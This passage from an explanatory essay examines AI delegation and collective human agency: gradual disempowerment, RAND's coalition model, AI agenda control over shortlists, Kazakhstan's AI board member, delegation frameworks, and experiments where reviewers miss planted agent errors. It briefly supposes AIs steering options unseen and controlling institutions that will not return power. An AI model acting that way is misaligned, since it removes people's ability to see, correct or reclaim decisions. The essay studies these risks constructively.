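Ben's satisfaction an hour after sending his message is good evidence that he feels relieved, but it meets almost none of these conditions, since he hasn't read the message. If he read it next month, understood what it committed him to and still stood by it, an outsider would need a strong reason to say that the offer wasn't his, though his sister could still tell him it was unfair.

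## Can delegation that harms no one individually weaken people collectively?

Ben can't learn from his own case what happens when millions of people delegate, though he may be the best judge of whether his message was right for him. Someone who gains from every task they hand over could still belong to a group that is losing influence over its employers, its government or its own decisions.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

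Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the best-known version of this worry. Their argument doesn't require a hostile AI or a sudden crisis. It goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. As AI learns to do more of the work, they need people less.
3. Competition rewards organisations that hand over more, even if their leaders would rather not.
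4. Workers lose bargaining power and citizens lose influence. Because economic power also affects politics and culture, a loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely.
5. Eventually people can't get their influence back, because the institutions they would use no longer depend on them.

The claim that institutions respond to people they need has some support from history. Strikes work because employers need workers. Political scientists have also argued that governments funded by oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens than governments funded by taxes, though they dispute how strong this effect is.

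Organisations are handing over some work. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 MIT study of more than 20 companies, where workers were shifting from operating processes by hand towards supervising automated systems. The study found no consistent change in the skills their jobs required. Because these companies still need people as supervisors, the shift is only weak evidence that workers are losing their leverage.

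*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that competition from more automated rivals may force companies to replace employees they would prefer to keep. This depends on AI doing the work better or more cheaply, which it doesn't yet do everywhere.

The broad loss of influence and its permanence are forecasts. As EconoTimes points out, the paper presents a scenario without a probability or timetable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent loss, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to show how people would lose all of these.

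### How individual gains add up to a loss

Sensible choices can add up to a bad result when part of their cost falls on other people. Suppose each of n people gains b by delegating a task, but in doing so costs every member of the group, including themselves, c. Then:

delegating benefits the individual if b > c

everyone is worse off when all of them delegate if n × c > b

In a group of 100 people, say each person who delegates gains 3 but causes everyone, including themselves, to lose 0.05. Each person is then 2.95 better off delegating, whatever the others do. But if all 100 delegate, each gains 3 and loses 5.

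Delegation that harms no one individually may still erode the knowledge people share. In a model from researchers at MIT, people who get good answers from AI put less effort into learning, and that effort builds the knowledge everyone relies on. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI makes them worse off. Nobody has measured such a loss across a whole society.

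No AI takes power from anyone in this example. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that what humans cannot do matters more than what AIs can do.

### RAND's model of group decisions

In their RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make collective losses of agency measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can get an option chosen by agreeing on it, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

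On one account, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions because organisations automate their roles. In AI enfranchisement, AIs join the group that makes the decisions. In AI agenda control, AIs influence which options reach the people who decide.

A council of five people who vote by majority shows how the measures work. Any three of them can decide a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

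| What changes | Who votes | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Two people lose their seats | 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two AIs join | 5 people, 2 AIs | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| An AI picks the options | 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |

When the AIs join, people can win without them only if four of the five agree. When an AI picks the options, the number of people who must agree doesn't change. To detect agenda control, we have to ask whether three people who agree could get any feasible option chosen, including those the AI left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the missing options.

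In October 2025, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board. According to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), SKAI had taken part in six board meetings by early January. It gave an opinion on each question and, like the other directors, voted for almost everything. Its vote therefore probably changed few results, if any, but it did change which coalitions had enough votes to decide a question.

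Moon and Boudreaux also describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to leave it: AIs in control would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AIs from so many institutions would be expensive. These are reasonable predictions about institutions, but they don't follow from the mathematics of coalitions.

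Having only one minimal coalition isn't necessarily bad either. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all its members, so each juror has a veto. The end state is therefore alarming only if the coalition leaves most people out or consists largely of AIs.

### People cast every vote, but AI picks the shortlist

Suppose the council has $100,000 to divide between a playground and road repairs. The five councillors would ideally spend $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $70,000 on the playground. Residents have sent in 200 plans, so the council asks an AI to shortlist the best two. It picks one that spends $60,000 on the playground and one that spends $85,000.

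Each councillor votes for the plan closer to their ideal. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) uses a similar rule to model groups that vote on compromises written by an AI mediator. The last column of the table shows how the councillors would have voted between the $60,000 plan and a $40,000 plan that the AI left out.

| Councillor's ideal | Vote between $60,000 and $85,000 | Vote between $60,000 and $40,000 |
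|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| $30,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $70,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Result | $60,000 wins 5–0 | $40,000 wins 3–2 |

The council unanimously approves a plan that would have lost to one it never saw. Any plan costing more than $20,000 and less than $60,000 would have beaten the winner. The AI could produce this result without a goal of its own, for example by favouring plans with detailed drawings, which expensive playgrounds tend to have.

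Nothing seems wrong if we look at each councillor individually. Each used AI as a tool, for a purpose the council had chosen. They read both plans, argued about them and voted on their own judgement, so they were fully present. None lost any skill, and all sincerely preferred the winning plan to the alternative. They could have rejected the shortlist, but they had no reason to.

Three councillors each lost something, since they would have preferred the $40,000 plan. They can't see the loss by comparing the two plans in front of them. They could find it by reading all 200, but the council delegated that work. In the gradual disempowerment argument, the loss is even harder to see, because each act of delegation may really benefit the person who makes it.

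Like Ben, the council asked for the "best" plans without saying what that meant. Ben could have corrected his mistake by deciding what he wanted. But a councillor who knows what she wants can't correct the council's mistake alone, because that takes three votes and she may not know that two colleagues agree with her.

### Wouldn't people notice and resist?

People who regard AI as a normal technology expect it to spread over decades, which would give institutions time to respond. That is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence suddenly. But the incentives in the argument would be the same at any speed, and a slow change may be harder to notice.

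Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, treat people as onlookers, and neglect collective action, conflict and differences between countries. English textile workers acted collectively when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did American screenwriters when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths rather than converge on a single global outcome, because they regulate AI differently.

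SKAI's board seat provoked this kind of resistance. An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the regulator replied in January 2026 that only a natural person may be a company director. Enforcing that rule would remove SKAI's vote, but the fund could still show its directors SKAI's opinion on every question.

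Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but its success also depends on leverage. A screenwriters' strike hurts studios because they need scripts, and it would hurt them less if AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much. Jedlička says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while institutions still need the people who resist.

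Institutions can also be slow to adapt, even when they have promised to. In 2022, the Pentagon assigned an office to oversee responsible use of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled only three of the ten positions for this work by February 2026. Of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. These delays don't show that the Pentagon has lost control of its AI.

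A different objection is that people have always delegated collectively. Clerks, editors and committee chairs have long chosen which options others get to vote on, and a biased clerk could have given the council the same two plans. But the council can question a clerk, and neighbouring towns employ different clerks with different biases. If hundreds of councils used the same AI, they could all lose the cheaper playgrounds at once. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly suggest that institutions that share models may fail at the same time.

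One commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' forum post doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers can cheaply align each AI with its designers' intentions. The commenter worries more about some people using AI to take power from others. Well-aligned assistants might warn people about shared losses and help them coordinate. But in the example with 100 people, an assistant that faithfully serves one person would still recommend delegating unless it could get the others to hold back too.

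That sort of coordination usually requires rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that law will be a key way to keep people involved in important decisions when competition pushes them out. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating an AI system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into one result, then checking it against the formal standards that social choice theorists apply to voting systems. The council could, for instance, require every shortlist to include any plan that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. To comply, the AI would have to find out what the councillors wanted before it chose the shortlist.

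### Warning signs

RAND's Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how widely an AI's authority extends. He stresses trends over time because each handover to AI may make sense by itself.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people in experiments relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. This is some evidence that people get worse at overriding AI, but it doesn't show whether people in real institutions are overriding AI less often. Even if they were, the falling rate would be ambiguous, like Carla's and Dev's agreement rates.

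The evidence on time to decide is mostly anecdotal. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and resources. He wanted agents to do the work and then report back, though with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* also quotes a border agency official at the same event who supports human involvement. If the first official is right about his department, budget cuts are leaving people there less time to review decisions, whether or not the AI becomes more capable.

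*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes the scope of government AI widening from advising on single decisions to managing continuing operations. A county in Pennsylvania uses risk scores to help screen child welfare cases, while Los Angeles and New York use AI to adjust traffic signals as conditions change. These examples show that some systems have broad authority, but not how quickly that authority is spreading. Santoro says that public administration hasn't yet fully adopted the integrated systems that companies use.

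Kulveit and colleagues propose broader indicators: AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and how much governments and courts use it. They do not specify what level of any of these should prompt action.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) defines a single score, the Collective Autonomy Index, for a group of people and AIs:

index = average, across all the AIs, of (autonomy × reach)

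An AI's reach is the number of members its output directly affects, divided by the highest such number for any AI in the group. This index can reflect the influence of an AI that picks the shortlist, which a count of votes would miss. But it can mislead because it averages across AIs. If the council's AI has an autonomy of 0.5 and affects all five councillors, the index is 0.5. If the council adds an equally autonomous AI that only sends minutes to one councillor, the index falls to 0.3, even though the first AI's influence hasn't changed.

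Moon and Boudreaux recommend requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. The council would meet this requirement because all five of its votes are human. They also recommend measuring when AI influences which options people see, and checking whether an organisation could go back to human decision-making. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decisions.

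The council could run a small audit itself. Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking an AI anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If each councillor had written down an amount before seeing the shortlist, they would have known that three of the five wanted to spend $40,000 or less, and could have asked why both plans cost more.

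## Which tests would separate the two kinds of delegation?

The council's audit works only for shortlists, but researchers have proposed more general tests for delegation. Most of these tests examine the arrangement between the person and the AI, and don't depend on whether the AI is a tool.

### Mateescu's five conditions

Mateescu, writing in September 2026, calls delegation legitimate when it is compatible with human agency, and proposes five conditions for it. Each has a question to ask, features to look for and a typical way of failing:

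| Condition | Question | What to look for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Can users choose what they delegate, and change it later? | Separate permissions, explicit settings, a way to revoke | The system gets its authority from default settings or one broad consent |
| Bounded scope | Does the system's authority have clear limits? | Spending limits, task boundaries, rules for referring decisions back | The system comes to do more than the user agreed to |
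| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what the system did and why? | Activity logs, summaries, explanations | The chain of actions becomes too opaque to follow |
| Contestability | Can users interrupt, challenge or reverse an action? | Overrides, rollback, human review | Users can't contest an action once it has happened |
| Preserved capacities | Do users still have opportunities to supervise, understand and judge? | Periodic reviews, active confirmations | Users gradually stop taking part |

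Mateescu applies the conditions to Copilot Actions, a Microsoft feature that books restaurants and buys tickets in the background. Users authorise each task by starting it themselves, and they set the feature's scope by choosing which services it can access. It is still unclear how years of use would affect their judgement. Mateescu was less worried about Calendar.help, an older scheduling assistant, because its users often exchanged messages with it and could see what it was doing.

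The conditions catch some bad arrangements that the tool framing can miss. For example, an agent that can spend money only because its user never changed a default setting fails the authorisation condition, even if it follows every instruction.

But they don't separate Ana from Ben, who had the same chance to read and stop the message. Ben's approval of a message he hadn't read even looks like an "active confirmation", one of the signs that he is keeping his capacities. Mateescu asks whether people have opportunities to supervise and judge, not whether they use them. A company could likewise formally meet the fifth condition by adding a button, without checking whether anyone was still able to judge.

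### Matching the arrangement to the task

Tomašev and colleagues assess the task, asking whether an action is reversible and how hard its result is to verify. In what they call contract-first decomposition, a delegator who can't verify a task's result splits the task into smaller parts until somebody can check the result of each part.

Tomašev and colleagues designed this procedure for reliability, but Ben could also have used it to find which part of the question was his to decide. An agent can find out what home care costs, which benefits his mother qualifies for and how long each sibling would spend driving, and Ben could check the answers. That leaves the question of how much he and his sister each owe their mother, which no further splitting would turn into something an agent could get verifiably right.

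Tomašev and colleagues are more specific than Mateescu about the scope of an agent's permissions. An agent could hold standing permission for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes areas, it would get permission only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If it passed work to another agent, it could pass on only the permissions that work required. They are less strict about skills, however. Mateescu makes keeping people's capacities a condition, while they treat it as one goal that a delegator may weigh against cost, speed and quality.

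*From Assistants to Agents*, a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, offers a third framework. In *Behind the Paper*, its author describes two familiar pictures of AI, as a tool and as an autonomous actor, and explains finding both incomplete. An AI's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals and technical design, so the author looks at the whole arrangement. *From Fear to Framework* turns this approach into four questions: who sets the process in motion, what kinds of decisions people delegate, who can monitor and intervene, and who remains answerable.

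Ana and Ben have the same answers to three of these questions, since both started the process, could have intervened, and are answerable to their families. Their answers differ on the question about decisions, because Ana delegated the wording and Ben delegated the offer. But none of the four questions covers what happens to the person over time, so Ana's answers might not change even if she sent such letters for ten years and forgot how to write one.

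### What people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked each of 289 US adults about nine everyday tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do it all. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. Only 15 per cent of all answers were 4, and 16 per cent were 0.

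The researchers argue that a single scale hides several choices. They distinguish execution (how much of the work the AI does), collaboration (how involved the person stays), leadership (how far the AI directs the work) and authority (whether the person can approve, review or override what matters). One participant wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any, which would delegate nearly all the execution while leaving the authority with the participant.

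The ratings partly support the distinction. People who wanted the AI to lead more also wanted it to do more. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the amount of collaboration people thought a task needed had no clear link to how much they would hand over.

The evidence on authority is thinner because no rating scale measured it. It comes from people's descriptions of how they wanted the AI to work, and only 8.8 per cent of the 2,156 usable descriptions explicitly reserved review, approval or the final say for the person. Others may have taken the final say for granted or not thought about it. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy". That fits many of the answers they quote, but the 8.8 per cent figure is not enough to support it.

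A preference isn't a test of agency either. Ana's and Ben's messages both count as communication, the area where people were most likely (25 per cent) to want an AI to do everything. We can't tell from the survey whether those people were thinking of a message like Ana's or one like Ben's.

### Four checks that involve the person

An auditor could inspect most of Mateescu's indicators without meeting a user. Four checks would reveal more because each requires the user to do something.

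The simplest test is to take the AI away and see how well the person does without it, as researchers have done with programmers, students and Othello players. A low score means little without an earlier score or a comparison group, since the person may never have had the skill. What the test covers also matters. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) argues that schools should check whether students can defend work they did with AI, revise it and apply it to a new case. An equivalent test for adults would check whether they can explain a decision they delegated and adjust it when circumstances change.

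Another test is to plant an error and see whether the person catches it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect, and the researchers had warned everyone that those checks covered only the basics. One program was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

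In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the automatic checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look over its own code. Someone could expose the missing refunds by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it. Judging by the number of reviews, oversight would have looked diligent in nearly all of the 71 cases.

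One planted error isn't enough to judge anyone. Participants caught between 8 and 75 per cent of the hidden defects, depending on the task. They caught half when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 in 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. That last figure comes from six people, but if the effect is real, a person's score depends partly on how the preceding tasks went.

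*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers: the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It reports that nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers.

A third test is to ask people, after time away from the AI, whether they still endorse what it decided for them. They would first say what they remember deciding, then see what they actually approved, and then say whether they would approve it again. None of the three frameworks includes this test, which is an inference from Sharma and colleagues' definition of situational disempowerment.

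The last check is to try to revoke the delegation. On an ordinary day, the user would switch the agent off and see whether it stops, what they can undo and whether they can manage without it. The test is an inference from requirements in the literature. Mateescu requires that people can withdraw an agent's authority, as do Tomašev and colleagues, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes permissions that expire on a set date and that the owner can cancel sooner. Yao adds that a right to opt out means little if using it brings delay, suspicion or worse service. Tomašev and colleagues would let users withdraw consent at any time but accept that exit penalties may apply, so a system could meet their standard and fail Yao's.

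For Ana and Ben, the likely results are:

| Check | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Take the AI away | Can say what she wants for her mother and write the letter | Can write a letter, but may not know what to propose |
| Plant an error | Probably catches it | Misses it, because he doesn't read the draft |
| Ask again after reflection | Probably stands by her letter | Unknown until he reads his |
| Try to revoke | Can cut off the agent but can't unsend the letter | The same |

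Planting an error in the draft is the quickest way to separate them. If Ana told the agent she could manage one day a week and the draft offered three, she would very likely notice. Ben never gave a number, so he couldn't call three days a mistake even if he read it. For him, the error would have to be factual, such as the wrong name for his mother, and missing it would show that he hadn't read the message, not that the plan went against his values. The tester would also need to stop the drafts from being sent, or a participant's brother might receive a false offer.

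If Ben did poorly after the AI was taken away, that one result wouldn't show that delegating had made him less capable, because he didn't know what to propose before he used the agent either. It would be evidence of harm if he kept asking the agent to settle family questions and found them harder to think about each time.

He could even pass the reflection test, if he reads his message in a month and still stands by it. A person can fail one test and pass another, so a total of the passes would not show which kind of loss occurred.

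### Skills people would gladly lose

Mateescu's fifth condition protects the capacities people use to supervise and judge, so it needn't count forgetting long division as a loss of agency, as a general test of unaided performance seems to. Yao is more specific about which abilities matter. People have stopped grinding grain and using logarithm tables without losing any agency that matters, but they should keep the ability to set aims, give and ask for reasons, challenge decisions, refuse or change an arrangement, and take part in the practices through which people learn judgement. Yao supports this by imagining an AI that carries out every task perfectly once it has a goal. People would still need these abilities, because perfect execution doesn't settle which goals are worth having.

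So the best reply is to test only the skills a person needs to direct and judge the work. But doing the work and judging it often draw on the same skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, though these groups had only seven and six members. Frequent use of AI agents, by contrast, had no clear link to catching the defects. A programmer who is glad to stop writing code may therefore also lose the ability to notice that the refunds are missing.

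Nobody needs to have every skill themselves, though. Yao points out that a patient can ask why a recommendation suits them without being able to train a diagnostic model, provided they can reach someone with the knowledge and independence to answer. It therefore seems reasonable to give up a skill if someone within reach still has it and isn't just asking the same AI.

### Who decides which capacities matter?

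Any list of abilities worth keeping reflects someone's view of a good life, and imposing such a list on adults for their own good is paternalism. This applies to Yao's list too, since Yao presents it as a proposed minimum, not a validated scale.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that delegation systems occasionally give people work the AI could have done, to keep them in practice. If an assistant secretly handed one email in ten back to its user, it would be managing that user. If the user had asked for this, it would be more like paying a piano teacher to set exercises.

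The strongest reply to the objection is that a check can inform people without forbidding anything. It can show confident reviewers that they miss most planted errors, which they couldn't have learned by introspection, and they may still decide that the errors don't matter. Another reason to leave the choice with people is that they want such different things. In the survey, 32 per cent of answers about mental health tasks were for no AI at all, and 10 per cent were for handing over everything. Wheeler and colleagues also found that people who worried more that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation, and a regulator can't know who those people are.

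Companies could also build in what Yao calls formative friction, such as asking users to state a goal before the AI starts optimising. Yao wants any such step to match the stakes, avoid excluding disabled or overworked people, and be open to challenge by users. Somebody still has to choose the default, and most users will probably keep it.

Leaving the choice to the delegator works only when the delegator bears the consequences. A police officer can't waive the need for judgement on behalf of the woman whose risk he is assessing. Yao suggests auditing who becomes more capable and who becomes less capable. A lawyer may draft faster and keep the expertise to spot errors, while the client comes to understand less about the choices made in their name. Ben's case is mixed because the decision is partly his, but his sister has to live with it too.

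A harder problem is that losing a skill can change how much a person values it. Someone who hasn't written a letter in ten years may have forgotten what they got from it, and so not miss it. It would help to ask people early and repeatedly whether they value the skill, while they could still go back to using it. But if someone valued it at 30 and doesn't at 40, no check can establish which answer should count.

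### Choosing to defer

Suppose Ben had looked at how the agent weighed other families' interests, told it to offer no more than one weekend a month, and let his sister know that the proposal came from an AI he had decided to trust. He would be deferring, but by his own choice, much like a patient who chooses a surgeon. He could fail to say what the plan should be without losing anything he cared about. The reflection check should cover both whether he endorses the plan and whether he endorses having left it to the agent, because he could regret the plan and still stand by his decision to delegate it.

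A fully informed person can defer, but information goes out of date. The agent or Ben's mother may change. An expiry date on the delegation helps because it makes Ben decide again, but it stops helping once he approves renewals without reading them.

People sometimes have good reason to want a delegation they can't revoke. A gambler might ask an agent to hold their bank card for a month and ignore any pleas to return it. Mateescu's authorisation condition requires that users can always suspend or revoke an agent's authority, so it would forbid this, even though the arrangement protects the gambler's considered aim. Mateescu could answer that the condition exists to keep delegation tied to what people really intend, and that a short lock with a fixed end does so. That answer is persuasive for a month-long lock but not for a lifelong one, because the gambler might acquire good reasons to change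 the arrangement and be unable to do so.

### When supervision costs more than it saves

The conditions can also conflict. People delegate to save time and attention, and oversight uses up both. Dissanayake and colleagues say outright that exhaustive review would defeat the point of delegating. A simple sum shows when a check is worth making:

check if (chance of an error) × (chance of catching it) × (cost of missing it) > cost of checking

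Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1 task in 20, and a reviewer who spends five minutes checking each task catches 40 per cent of the mistakes, close to the rate in *Looks Fine to Me*. If a missed mistake takes an hour to fix, checking saves an average of 1.2 minutes of repair per task, which is less than the time spent checking. If a missed mistake takes ten hours to fix, checking is worthwhile because it saves an average of 12 minutes per task.

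*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) recommends that people approve rules in advance so that they don't have to approve every action. The rules define a "delegation envelope". The agent acts alone inside it, asks at the boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone or does nothing. When the agent can't be sure whether an action falls within the rules, it acts only if:

P(the action meets the rules) ≥ α(severity of the action)

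The threshold α never falls as severity rises, so an agent might archive a newsletter at 80 per cent confidence but need 99.9 per cent to pay a bill. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want systems to require more of a person's attention when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, and to interrupt less otherwise, because people who get too many requests start approving them by habit.

This is the best general answer to the conflict, but it depends on the agent knowing when it is unsure, because an overconfident agent won't ask. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work and that nobody can list every possible failure beforehand, so someone has to supervise while the agent is running. Where that is true, there may be no easy way to oversee the agent, and the person has to accept the risk or not delegate.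 In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that development teams record why a job needs an agent when something simpler might do.

Ana faces hardly any conflict, since reading a letter takes her a minute and writing it would take an evening. Reading would take Ben a minute too, but he delegated to avoid deciding, not to save the time it takes to write a letter. Supervising well enough to make the plan his own would require him to decide.
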